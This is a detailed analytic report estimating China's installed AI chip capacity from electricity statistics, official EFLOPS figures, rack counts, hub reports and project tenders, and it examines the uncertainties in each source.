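The AI share in step 3 is an assumption, and the evidence for its minimum and maximum is loose. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) describes one AI site in Zhangjiakou with 169 MW of IT power. If it ran at 70 percent load all year, it would account for 13 percent of the city's IT power, so 20 percent is a cautious minimum. The maximum of 80 percent may be too high. Heying Data, which has 700 MW of IT capacity in service in Zhangjiakou, mainly serves large internet companies. One of its managers told Beijing Daily that data centers like these support online shopping, live video and digital gifts of money. The meters record the electricity for these services together with that for any AI work at the site.

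The two values in step 4 come from Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites. Its figures for Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, 169 MW for 32,000 H100e, give 5.3 kilowatts per H100e because Epoch AI believes the chips are Nvidia H20s. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives 221 MW for 123,000 H100e, or 1.8 kilowatts per H100e. The choice of chip therefore changes the answer threefold, and it matters more here than in a national estimate, where different companies' choices partly average out.

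If the chips averaged 70 percent of their maximum draw, between 50,000 and 580,000 H100e were installed and in service. Zhangjiakou's official capacity of 260 EFLOPS in FP16 equals about 263,000 H100e. This is well within the range, but a figure half or twice as large would fit almost as well. If all that capacity consisted of H20s, it would need almost 1.4 GW of IT power at full load, about 50 percent more than everything in the city drew on average. So either Zhangjiakou's chips are more efficient than H20s, or many of them stood idle in 2025 or arrived later.

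An analyst who converts only the increase in electricity use doesn't have to guess how much power the older servers use. Zhangjiakou's electricity use rose by 3.368 TWh in 2025, which is 323 MW of IT power at the same PUE. If all of that power went to AI, it could run 61,000 to 180,000 H100e at full power. This range is narrower, but the method assumes that ordinary computing stayed constant, and it does not count the AI chips already running in 2024.

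### Power that bypasses the grid

Some data centers now receive electricity over private lines from wind and solar farms. China's first such project began operating in Ulanqab in July 2025. It combines 300 MW of wind and solar capacity with batteries and a 16-kilometer line, and Xinhua reports that it supplies 848 million kWh a year for the site's own use. That is an average of 97 MW, about a tenth of the load in the city's official figure.

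A meter at the site records this electricity, but it is unclear whether Ulanqab's statistics bureau adds it to the city's total. Southern Grid's figure covers electricity sold, so it would leave out whatever a data center generates for itself. Green power that a company buys under contract doesn't cause this gap, because it comes through the public grid and is metered as usual. More than half of the electricity that Zhangjiakou's computing centers used in 2025 was green power. Most of that was bought under contract, since the city's direct lines were still at the approval stage in September 2026.

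Direct supply could soon be too large to ignore. In October 2026, Science and Technology Daily counted 14 approved direct-connection projects in Ulanqab, with 5.46 GW of wind and solar capacity. A month later, Xinhua counted five renewable projects attached to data centers there, with 1.9 GW. If the projects produce as much per megawatt as the first one, they will supply between 5 and 15 TWh a year, depending on which count is used. The city's data centers now use about 8 TWh a year.

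The number of projects is also uncertain. China Youth Daily's *算力用电年均新增一千亿度以上，怎么接住？* (2026) repeats the figure of 14 projects for Ulanqab but reports only 12 such projects for computing facilities nationwide at the end of September. Some of Ulanqab's 14 may serve factories, or the city may have approved some of them after the national count.

National policy favors more of these lines. According to Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, the energy plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for connecting computing loads directly to clean power, a mechanism that was not in the previous plan. By September, 24 provinces had issued rules for it. Direct lines also save companies money. Guo reports that they lower the price by about 0.1 yuan per kWh, in a region where Ulanqab's data centers pay 0.32 to 0.38 yuan. An analyst who relied on grid sales could therefore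 see growth slow while the amount of computing kept rising.

### What a grid company can't observe

Even complete meter data would not show how much of the electricity goes to AI training. Wang Zesen told Yicai Global that grid operators can monitor the meter and the substation at their end of a connection but can't see how computing workloads run inside a facility. State Grid Jibei, for example, may know the electricity use of every large data center in northern Hebei without knowing which of them train models. How operators, investors and regulators might share information about workloads remains unresolved.

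Changes in a data center's load over time might help identify training. During an evening peak in August 2026, 11 computing centers in State Grid Jibei's area freed more than 100 MW within about ten minutes. Such flexible load may be training, because a company can pause a training run more easily than a service that users are waiting for. But video rendering and other batch work can wait too, and a data center can also cut its draw from the grid by switching to batteries. Monthly and yearly totals don't show these changes.

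A data center's location is also an unreliable guide to whether it is used for training or inference. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin Global that training is moving west for cheap energy while inference moves east to be near its users. But DeepSeek plans to install its 160,000 Huawei chips in the western city of Ulanqab and use them for inference. Under its development plan for 2026 to 2028, Ulanqab also aims to become a "token capital", tokens being the pieces of text that a model processes and produces when it answers requests. If the plan succeeds, inference will account for much of the city's future electricity use.

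## Official counts of computing capacity

The Chinese government also publishes a total for the speed of the country's AI hardware, which it calls "intelligent computing" capacity. The latest figure, for the end of September 2026, is 2,592 EFLOPS, or about 2.6 million H100e. It adds up rated speeds, so it includes idle chips and doesn't separate training from inference. The total doubled in the second half of 2025, and new chips probably account for only part of the increase.

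### The published figures

Most of the figures come from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), whose officials announce them in speeches and at press conferences. Xiong Jijun, a vice minister, gave the June 2025 figure at an industry conference that August, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). Another vice minister, Zhang Yunming, announced the end-of-2025 figure in January 2026, according to China Daily (2026). In April he announced a figure that Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) dates to the end of March. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) covers June 2026, when the ministry also reported a utilization rate of 71.4 percent for computing facilities of all kinds. The September figure is from Zhou and Zhao's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026).

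The National Data Administration, which oversees data policy, also gave the same total for the end of 2025 in its annual report on digital development. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) quotes it as 1.59 million PFLOPS (1,590 EFLOPS). The data administration may have used the ministry's number, so its report isn't independent confirmation.

| End of | Intelligent computing (EFLOPS) | Issued by | H100e (millions) |
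|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | 0.80 |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | Implied by MIIT's growth rate for September 2026 | 1.07 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | MIIT and National Data Administration | 1.61 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | 1.90 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | 2.21 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT | 2.62 |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | MIIT | 9.91 |

Officials often leave out the number format, but the whole series appears to be in FP16. Tao gives that format for June 2025, and Xinhua gives it for December 2025 and, in a later report, for June 2026. The ministry also calculates growth across the series, and its figure of 177 percent for the year to June 2026 is the increase from 788 to 2,185.

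The 2030 target is part of the ministry's five-year plan for the communications sector, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). Reaching it requires growth of 44 percent a year from December 2025, but the total grew by 146 percent in the year to September 2026. If China kept adding 407 EFLOPS a quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, it would have about 9,500 EFLOPS at the end of 2030.

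The government also counts racks. Gu (2025), in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, gives the ministry's figure of 10.85 million standard racks in operation in June 2025. The data administration counted 13.73 million at the end of that year, according to Global Times. At a nominal 2.5 kilowatts each, 13.73 million racks have a capacity of 34 GW, close to the 32 GW of data-center capacity that Selvaraju and colleagues counted. Average IT power in 2025, calculated from the 170 TWh, was 13.9 GW, or about 40 percent of the racks' nominal capacity. Racks house every kind of server, so the count is a better measure of data-center construction than of AI capacity.

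### From EFLOPS to chips and electricity

The total for December 2025 converts in four steps:

1. Dividing 1,590 EFLOPS by the H100's peak FP16 speed, 989 trillion operations per second, gives 1.61 million H100e.
2. At 2 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, these chips and their servers would draw 3.2 GW at full load.
3. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.34, the average that Global Times reports for very large Chinese facilities, gives 4.3 GW.
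4. Over 8,760 hours that comes to about 38 TWh, or 22 percent of the 170 TWh that all computing centers used in 2025.

Twenty-two percent overstates AI's share for 2025, because many of the chips arrived late in the year. If capacity began the year near the 725 EFLOPS that the market researcher IDC estimated for 2024, it averaged about 940 EFLOPS. That much capacity would have used 22 TWh at full load, or 13 percent of all data-center electricity. If working chips average 70 percent of their maximum draw, the share falls to 9 percent, even with every chip in service. This is just below the 10 to 40 percent range that seemed possible from electricity data alone, and well below the 28 percent derived from Rystad's capacity figures. So if the official count is about right, either AI used a small part of China's data-center electricity in 2025 or its chips needed much more than 2 kilowatts per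 H100e.

The second possibility is plausible because the total doesn't show which chips China has. The same 1.61 million H100e could be 2.1 million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs or nearly 11 million of Nvidia's H20s, and the H20s would need more than twice as much power. Operators could also overstate their capacity. For many of its chips, Nvidia advertises a second FP16 speed, twice as high, that applies only when half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a fixed pattern, a mode training runs rarely use. An operator who used the higher figure would report twice as much capacity as the chips have in ordinary use, and the official statements don't specify which figure counts.

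Under the same conversion, the 2030 target is 9.9 million H100e, which would use about 233 TWh a year at full load. That is only 29 percent of the 800 TWh that the National Energy Administration expects data centers to use by then. More efficient chips would lower that percentage. The two agencies may be planning for different amounts of AI, or the energy forecast may include a large safety margin.

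### How the government counts

Older totals come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry, which estimated the hardware in use from sales. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) multiplies the number of AI chips shipped in China each year by the average speed of that year's chips, then adds up the most recent six years, assuming servers last about that long. It treats ordinary servers the same way and takes supercomputer capacity mainly from ranking lists. For 2020 the method gave 135 EFLOPS in FP32, made up of 77 for ordinary servers, 56 for AI chips and 2 for supercomputers. The total excludes personal computers and phones.

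A shipment count includes chips still in a warehouse and chips that failed after three years, and it probably misses smuggled ones. But it doesn't depend on what data-center operators choose to declare, so it is a useful check on the other method, which counts the equipment in computing centers. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) gives both totals for 2021, 140 EFLOPS in computing centers and 202 EFLOPS from shipments. For 2023, CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025) gives 230 and 435 EFLOPS.

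The two methods differed much more on AI hardware. CAICT attributes two thirds of the 435 EFLOPS, or about 290, to intelligent computing. The National Data Resource Survey Working Group's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*, a government survey, reports that intelligent computing made up 30 percent of computing-center capacity in 2023, which would be 69 of the 230 EFLOPS. If both totals are in FP32, as CAICT's earlier ones were, Chinese buyers had received about four times as much AI hardware as the computing-center count included. Some of the uncounted hardware may have been in company server rooms too small to count, and some may not have been installed yet. The computing-center count could therefore grow a great deal as existing hardware is added to it, even without any new chips.

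The current series appears to continue the computing-center count, which relies on operators to register their own equipment. For the ministry's census for 2024, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization issued a notice dated 6 January 2025, *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025). It told operators to enter every center with more than 100 standard racks in an online system, the China Computing Power Platform, and to update its data by 13 January. One hundred racks amount to 250 kilowatts of equipment, enough for about 190 H100s, so the threshold excludes only small clusters. The notice doesn't mention inspections. Operators and local governments seeking investors or subsidies have a reason to overstate their capacity, while a company with chips that the United States has banned from sale to China has a reason to leave them out.

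Since then the ministry has been connecting provincial monitoring systems to the platform. Ten had joined by August 2025, according to Huanqiu, and all 31 had joined by September 2026, according to Xinhua. He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, said the system can now show how much capacity the country has and monitor it in operation. Xinhua reports that the system was meant to solve problems including an unclear picture of existing resources and out-of-date monitoring. Those problems probably affected the 2025 totals, which predate the complete network. Xinhua does not explain how the platform calculates a center's EFLOPS. Most likely, it multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, as CAICT did with shipments. If so, automatic monitoring would improve the chip counts but not the ratings.

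The National Data Administration runs a separate monitoring platform. At the end of 2025 it covered 1,129 facilities and could direct work to 110 EFLOPS of capacity, according to Global Times. That is 7 percent of the intelligent-computing total. Coverage may have grown quickly since. 0dev's unsigned post *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS* cites the administration for a national total of 2,450 EFLOPS in July 2026, of which 1,450 was on the monitoring platform. The post is weak evidence, though its total fits between the ministry's figures for June and September. If it is correct, about 40 percent of the national total was outside the platform.

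### Why the older totals don't fit the new series

MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) sets a target of 300 EFLOPS of computing capacity for 2025. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) reports a total of 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. Both figures are in FP32 rather than FP16.

These older figures also cover more than AI hardware. The 2023 plan defines computing power as the sum of general, intelligent and supercomputing capacity, and intelligent computing was to provide only 35 percent of the planned 300 EFLOPS, or 105. The national survey puts intelligent computing at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. The June 2025 figure of 788 EFLOPS also covers only AI hardware, but comparing the two implies that capacity grew almost ninefold in half a year. Gu reports an estimate by IDC and the server maker Inspur that shows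 no such jump. It puts China's intelligent computing at 725 EFLOPS in 2024, only 8 percent below the official figure for June 2025.

The number format explains much of the difference between 90 and 725. The format changes the speed of a chip's matrix units by a factor of only about two, but the FP32 speed in a data sheet usually refers to the ordinary arithmetic units, which are far slower. The H100's FP16 speed is 15 times the 67 trillion operations per second that Nvidia gives for its ordinary units, while the H20's ratio is a little over three. A ratio of eight between the two counts is plausible for a mixture of chips, though the counts may also cover different machines. No single factor converts one series into the other, because the ratio depends on which chips China had and how CAICT or the ministry rated them.

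Official statements have also mixed the formats. For the first quarter of 2025, the ministry reported 748 EFLOPS of intelligent computing and gave its share of the country's total computing power as 35 percent. Together, these figures would put the total at more than 2,100 EFLOPS, seven times the target for that year. The 748 EFLOPS figure was almost certainly in FP16 and the percentage in FP32.

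### Did capacity double in six months?

The official total rose by 802 EFLOPS between June and December 2025, from 788 to 1,590. About 266 EFLOPS of this increase came by September, when the total was about 1,054, and about 536 came between September and December.

| Quarter | Increase (EFLOPS) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 40 | 5% |
| July to September 2025 | 266 | 34% |
| October to December 2025 | 536 | 51% |
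| January to March 2026 | 292 | 18% |
| April to June 2026 | 303 | 16% |
| July to September 2026 | 407 | 19% |

The last quarter of 2025 stands out. Its increase was almost twice as large as those of the quarters before and after it.

New chips must account for much of the half-year's rise, because the total has grown by about 300 EFLOPS or more in every quarter since. But 802 EFLOPS equals 811,000 H100e, or almost 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs, nearly seven times the number of Huawei chips that DeepSeek plans to install in Ulanqab. At full load, chips with that capacity would use about 1.6 TWh a month. Electricity use by internet data services was only about 0.9 TWh a month higher in the first half of 2026 than in October 2025, and chips added in 2026 and ordinary servers account for some of that increase. This is a rough comparison, because new chips may be idle for months and many AI clusters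 fall outside the category, but it provides no evidence that all the reported capacity was in use.

Wider coverage would explain the timing better. The census for 2024 took place at the turn of the year, and if the ministry repeated it a year later, the December total would include centers that the quarterly updates had missed. The rack count also suggests wider coverage. It rose by 2.75 million in the 18 months to June 2025, from the 8.1 million that CAICT gives for the end of 2023, and then by 2.88 million in the next six months. The racks added in those six months could hold 7.2 GW of equipment, while the average draw of all computing centers rose by only about 3 GW in the whole of 2025. Some of the new racks were surely empty, and others may have been in use for years before anyone registered them. The June rack count comes from the ministry and the December one from the data administration,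 and the two may define racks in use differently, which weakens the comparison.

IDC's figures also suggest that the official count came to include hardware it had previously missed. In February 2025, IDC and Inspur forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for that year, and the official total was 53 percent higher. This is only weak evidence, because forecasters also underestimate booms.

The ministry's published growth rate is evidence against the idea of wider coverage. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) repeats the rate of 177 percent for the year to June 2026, which the ministry must have calculated from the original 788. Statisticians who discover many uncounted machines would normally revise the earlier figure before publishing a growth rate. The ministry may have seen no need for a revision, or it may not have wanted to lower an impressive growth rate.

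A change of definition is the least likely explanation. Both totals are in FP16, so the ministry did not switch to a shorter format. A switch from ordinary speeds to Nvidia's doubled ones would explain nearly all of the rise from 788 to 1,590, since doubling 788 gives 1,576. But it would also mean that almost no new chips were added in six months of rapid building, and it would not explain the intermediate value of 1,054 unless operators changed over gradually.

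How much of the rise came from new chips and how much from better counting can't be determined precisely. A rough estimate assumes that the real increase in the last quarter of 2025 was the average of the increases in the quarters on either side, or 279 EFLOPS. The remaining 257 EFLOPS, about a third of the half-year's rise, would then come from better counting. That share would be larger if coverage also widened in the third quarter, and smaller if many companies happened to finish clusters before the end of the year. Either way, the doubling is not a reliable measure of how fast China acquired chips.

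### The "dark compute" story

In April 2026 the ministry's figure of 1,882 EFLOPS led to a claim that China had a vast pool of computing power unknown to outsiders. *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a South China Morning Post story carried by The Star, compared the figure with the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The figure was more than 6,000 times the combined computing power of the Chinese machines on that list, which implies that those machines total about 0.3 EFLOPS.

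The Top500 measures speed in FP64, the 64-bit format that scientists use for simulations, while the ministry uses FP16. The Star's story notes the difference and estimates that 1,882 EFLOPS in FP16 equals 120 to 230 EFLOPS in FP64. That alone reduces the gap from 6,000-fold to between 400-fold and 700-fold. Even the lower estimate is generous. An H100 reaches 67 trillion operations per second in FP64, so 1.9 million of them would reach about 127 EFLOPS, but many of China's chips are much slower in FP64, such as the H20, which reaches about one trillion.

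The rest of the gap comes from what each source counts. The Top500 lists individual machines whose owners have run a standard test and submitted the result. The ministry adds up the rated speeds of AI chips in computing centers across the country, whether or not the chips have ever been used together. Most AI companies, including American ones, don't submit their clusters to the Top500. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak FP16 speed of 99 EFLOPS, 55 times the 1.8 EFLOPS score of El Capitan, the American machine that led the list. By the same reasoning, any country with a large AI industry would have a huge pool of dark compute.

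The China AI Dispatch newsletter *The Dark Pool* (2026) takes the claim further and asks whether American chip controls ever limited what mattered. It puts the ministry's figure at more than six times the combined speed of all the supercomputers on the list, which it gives as roughly 300 exaflops, but later at 6,000 times the Top500 benchmark. These can't both be true, and the most likely cause is a confusion of units, since China's listed machines add up to roughly 300 petaflops, a thousand times less.

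Nine Chinese companies released leading models in one month, but this is weak evidence for the ministry's figure, although the newsletter also argues that they could not have done so without computing power on that scale. The newsletter's own example is GLM-5.1, a model that the Chinese company Zhipu trained on 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips. Each 910B is about half as fast as a 910C, so those chips add up to 38 EFLOPS, or 2 percent of the official total of 1,882 EFLOPS. Nine projects of that size, each with its own chips, would need less than a fifth of that total.

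Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500, said in 2023 that China had stopped submitting details of its most advanced machines, so the list understates Chinese supercomputing. Outsiders also cannot inspect the register behind the ministry's total. But that total, 1,882 EFLOPS, equals about 1.9 million H100e, which is within the range of 1.0 to 4.0 million estimated from China's electricity use for 2025, so it can be explained without assuming hidden capacity.

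## The East Data, West Computing program and its state-owned centers

The most publicized part of China's computing capacity is in data centers that the state planned, financed or owns. Many of them belong to East Data, West Computing, a program to build data centers in regions with cheap land and electricity. Local governments and state companies regularly publish plans, tenders and capacity totals for these centers, and analysts have used these documents to estimate how much compute China has. Most of the documents describe planned construction. The three state telecom operators publish figures for their existing capacity, but these add up to only about a tenth of the official national total for AI.

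### The plan of 2021

The program grew out of efforts in the 2010s by Guizhou, a poor southwestern province, to attract cloud-computing companies with tax exemptions, a cool climate and hydropower. *Energy and AI Coordination in the ‘Eastern Data Western Computing’ Plan* (Stokols, 2025) describes how four national agencies turned this local model into a national strategy in May 2021. The agencies included the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning body, and MIIT. The program officially launched in February 2022. It designated eight hub nodes and, within them, ten smaller areas called clusters where companies were to concentrate their construction.

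In 2022, 80 percent of China's computing was in the east and 70 percent of its renewable energy was in the west. The program gave the four remote hubs (Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia) work that can wait, such as offline analysis and backup. AI training is also this kind of work, though the program predates the boom in large language models.

Cheaper electricity saves less for AI than the planners expected for data centers in general. The NDRC said that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs. ChinaTalk's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* argues that chips and construction cost far more than operation, and puts electricity at about 5 percent of the three-year cost of a 400 MW facility. On that estimate, halving the price of power would save only about 2.5 percent of the three-year cost.

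Distance also adds costs. Hanso reports that a private line carrying one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be 75 percent of the total cost of a computing task. This is a serious problem for work that constantly sends data back and forth, but not for training, because such a line could carry a text dataset of 20 trillion tokens (about 80 terabytes at four bytes per token) in about a week.

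### What the hubs report

Hanso compiled the following figures from a Chinese industry website. Only the Zhangjiakou and Ningxia figures come with a number format.

| Hub | Clusters | Capacity in 2024 (EFLOPS) | Target (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | 22.8 in FP32 (Zhangjiakou) | 50 by 2025 (Zhangjiakou) |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | not given | over 45 by 2027 (Wuhu) |
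| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | 50.6 (Shaoguan) | 38 by 2025 (outside Shaoguan) |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | 15 (Sichuan), 3 (Chongqing) | 40 by 2027 (Sichuan), 35 by 2026 (Chongqing) |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | 55 | 150 by 2025 |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | 50.6 | 79 by 2025 (Horinger) |
| Gansu | Qingyang | 50 (Qingyang) | 100 by 2025 (Qingyang) |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | 31 in FP16 | 800 by 2027 in FP16 (Zhongwei) |

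These figures are too inconsistent to add together. They total 278 EFLOPS even without the Yangtze River Delta. The National Data Administration's total for all eight hubs was only 215.5 EFLOPS in the first quarter of 2025, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). The figures for Shaoguan and Inner Mongolia are identical, which may be a copying error. Zhongwei's target for 2027 is larger than the whole country's official AI capacity in June 2025.

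The Qingyang cluster in Gansu is an example of how an analyst can test such a claim. People's Posts and Telecommunications News reports that it had more than 50 EFLOPS of AI capacity and 31,000 standard racks in mid-2025. At a nominal 2.5 kilowatts each, the racks can hold 78 MW of equipment. If the 50 EFLOPS were in FP32, they would take about 750,000 H100s at the speed of the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, which is impossible for a site of this size. In FP16, they equal about 51,000 H100e. That many H100s would need about 66 MW with their servers, and Ascend 910Cs of the same total speed would need about 81 MW.

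The two figures are therefore consistent only if AI servers fill almost every rack. But Hanso cites a Beijing telecom association that found only 34 to 41 percent of racks in use in Qingyang, Gui'an and Zhongwei. At 41 percent, Qingyang's racks could power about 24,000 H100e. The official capacity may include chips that had not yet arrived, or it may be based on an 8-bit format or Nvidia's doubled speeds. The city may also have counted physical cabinets without converting them to standard racks, in which case the cabinets could hold much more equipment.

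AI hardware made up 80.8 percent of the hubs' 215.5 EFLOPS, or about 174 EFLOPS. If this AI figure is in FP16, it was 23 percent of the 748 EFLOPS the ministry reported nationally for that quarter. It is very unlikely to be in FP32, because the national survey found only 90 EFLOPS of AI capacity in that format a few months earlier. So either more than three quarters of China's AI capacity was outside the hubs, or the hub total covers only the designated clusters and leaves out most of Beijing and Shanghai.

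AI can account for a high share of EFLOPS even if most of the machines aren't for AI, since a single AI chip adds as much to the total as many ordinary servers. A high share is therefore consistent with a March 2026 report in a newspaper under MIIT, cited by ChinaTalk, that some western hubs still consisted mainly of general-purpose computing.

### Did computing move west?

ChinaTalk argues that the program has mostly pushed data centers to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. Its main evidence is a ranking of provinces based on data CAICT published in 2025. Hebei, which surrounds Beijing, comes first, followed by Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. ChinaTalk adds that only four of the eight hubs are remote, that delays discourage many eastern companies from moving their work, and that skilled staff are hard to find in the west.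 In 2021, north, east and south China had 87.5 percent of the country's data-center workers.

The ranking supports this argument less than it seems to. ChinaTalk gives the order without amounts, so Hebei may have slightly more capacity than Guizhou or several times as much. It also uses the ranking to show where the chips are, although it describes CAICT's data as covering data centers in general. Hebei ranks first partly because of the program, which has one of its ten clusters there, in Zhangjiakou. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia both rank above Shanghai and Beijing, even though their economies are much smaller. ChinaTalk suggests that western centers answer requests from people nearby, but Qingyang's cluster mainly serves the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News.

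More recent evidence also favors the west. Electricity use has grown faster in the Inner Mongolia hub than in the hub around Beijing, and DeepSeek chose Ulanqab as the site for its Huawei chips. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026) describes data centers as moving on a large scale to western areas rich in renewable energy. Stokols found steady investment in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia and Zhangjiakou, but expected Gansu and Ningxia to struggle to attract much beyond the state telecom companies. He found a possible exception even there. A data-center executive told him that a subsidiary of the executive's company, located in one of the designated hubs, was probably training models on restricted Nvidia chips.

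Existing data centers are still largely in the east, while some of the largest new AI sites are in Inner Mongolia and northern Hebei. The dispute over location has little effect on a national estimate, because a chip can do the same amount of work anywhere. It does matter for deciding where to look, because an analyst who searched only the four remote hubs would miss most of the country's capacity.

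### Counting centers from plans and tenders

Chinese local governments publish approvals for investment projects, and state-owned builders must invite bids for construction and equipment. An analyst can collect these documents, remove duplicates, and record each project's location, cost, planned capacity and sometimes chip type. State media also publish their own counts. Hanso gives a total of 60 intelligent computing centers in 2023. By late 2024 China had nearly 150 in operation and almost 400 more planned or under construction, according to a Science and Technology Daily article cited by ChinaTalk.

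Such counts are a poor measure of capacity because the projects differ so much in size. One center in Dezhou, Shandong, cost about 200 million yuan, while another in Shuanghe, Xinjiang, was to cost 2.3 billion yuan and provide 5 EFLOPS. The 400 planned centers would add 2,000 EFLOPS if all were as large as Shuanghe's, but only about 170 if all were as small as Dezhou's and cost the same per EFLOPS as Shuanghe's.

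Adding up project costs reduces this problem. The Chinese business magazine Caijing found at least 30 tenders for AI computing centers between January and mid-October 2024, worth at least 27.5 billion yuan in total, according to an early-2025 article in ChinaTalk. At Shuanghe's cost per EFLOPS, that would pay for about 60 EFLOPS, or 8 percent of the capacity that IDC estimated for China in 2024. Caijing's list was incomplete, but it suggests that the many local projects held a modest share of the country's chips.

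Equipment tenders provide more information than building tenders. China Mobile invited bids for more than 9,200 servers with Huawei's Ascend chips. ChinaTalk calculates that the order covers about 36,000 to 74,000 chips, at four to eight per server. If they are Ascend 910Bs, their combined speed is 14 to 28 EFLOPS. The range would be much narrower if the tender specified the server model, but an analyst would still have to check that Huawei delivered the servers.

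The official count of 42 clusters at the end of 2025 is more useful because each cluster has at least 10,000 chips, for a total of at least 420,000. That many chips would provide 26 percent of the official national computing capacity if they were all H100s, 10 percent if they were Ascend 910Bs and 4 percent if they were H20s. The rest of the capacity must be in smaller centers or in clusters well above the minimum size, but the count doesn't show how much is in each.

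### Nvidia chips in the desert

The best-known study of project documents is a July 2025 Bloomberg News investigation, whose main findings skybrian quotes in *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*. The reporters analyzed investment approvals, tender documents and company filings and found plans to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in China's western deserts. Most of the chips were to go to a single compound in Xinjiang, where they could train large language models.

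The companies could not legally buy these chips without licenses that the US government had not granted, and they did not explain in their documents how they would get the chips. Bloomberg confirmed that construction was under way in Yiwu County but found no evidence that China had obtained 115,000 banned chips or could do so. People familiar with the US investigations believed there were banned chips in China but knew of no smuggling network that could bring more than 100,000 of them to one place.

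News reports can confuse planned chip purchases with completed ones. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* has a headline that presents the plan as a completed purchase, although its text raises the question of whether China can get the chips. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* describes the deployment as a plan and includes Nvidia's warning that smuggled products are no basis for large, efficient data centers. If each chip were as fast as an H100, the 115,000 chips would provide 114 EFLOPS, or 14 percent of the official total for June 2025, which is enough to affect a national estimate.

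The approvals also seem to conflict with national policy. According to ChinaTalk, the NDRC had stopped granting energy quotas for new data centers by late 2024, with possible exceptions for projects that used Huawei chips in one of the eight hubs. Plans for the desert projects specified Nvidia chips, and Xinjiang is not a hub, yet Asia Business Daily dates the approvals to the fourth quarter of 2024. Local officials may have approved the investments before the companies had their energy quotas. If so, the approvals are even weaker evidence that the centers will operate.

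A data center in Xinjiang may also be used for something other than training AI models. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates security threats, studied the region's data centers using government documents from 2024 and 2025 and concluded that they support mass surveillance. One contract, for a vocational school, calls for American processors, graphics cards and facial-recognition hardware to track students' movements and meals. These chips are too weak to fall under the export controls on AI chips.

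### From announcement to working chips

A project can stall at any stage between its announcement and the start of useful work, and each stage leaves a different kind of evidence.

| Stage | Usual evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Development plans, press conferences | Zhongwei's target of 800 EFLOPS by 2027 |
| Approved | Investment approvals, energy quotas | Desert centers for 115,000 Nvidia chips |
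| Built | Rack counts, satellite images | Qingyang's 31,000 standard racks |
| Equipped | Purchase contracts, company filings | China Telecom's 70.8 EFLOPS of its own |
| Working | Utilization rates, electricity use | China Mobile's rate of over 90 percent for resources in service |

The capacity in use can be far below what was planned. Science and Technology Daily described one western center where servers occupied less than half of the racks and were busy less than 30 percent of the time, so less than 15 percent of the planned capacity was in use.

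Official totals are supposed to include equipped capacity, but hub targets include planned capacity, and it is often unclear which of the two a local announcement refers to. An analyst who adds figures from different stages will also count some chips more than once, because the same project might appear first in a province's plan, later in a tender and finally in a telecom operator's total.

Some local governments have changed their contracts so that more projects reach the last stage. Zhongwei now rewards builders only after they have found customers and installed equipment, Hanso reports. Dezhou required the winning bidder to run its center for at least five years and set a minimum yearly revenue from computing, according to ChinaTalk. Projects with such terms are more likely to end up with working chips, so they deserve more weight in an estimate than projects that have only been approved.

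### "Fake" clusters

Even installed chips may be unable to train a large model together. An Lin, who directs a research center at Alibaba Cloud, calls a 10,000-chip cluster "fake" if its chips are spread over several data centers, with a few hundred or a few thousand in each. He calls it "pseudo" if the chips are all in one data center but the operator divides them among several models. A true cluster can train a single model on all 10,000 chips at once, which requires very fast connections, software that distributes the work, and ways to keep training when chips fail.

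ChinaTalk, which reports An's definitions, says many companies and local governments rushed to buy chips in 2023 and 2024 without the skills to connect them. An works for a company that sells well-run computing, so he has an interest in criticizing amateurs, but the technical difference he describes is real. Ten thousand chips of the kind DeepSeek used could train its V3 model in about 12 days if no time were lost to chips waiting for one another, while a site with one thousand would need almost four months.

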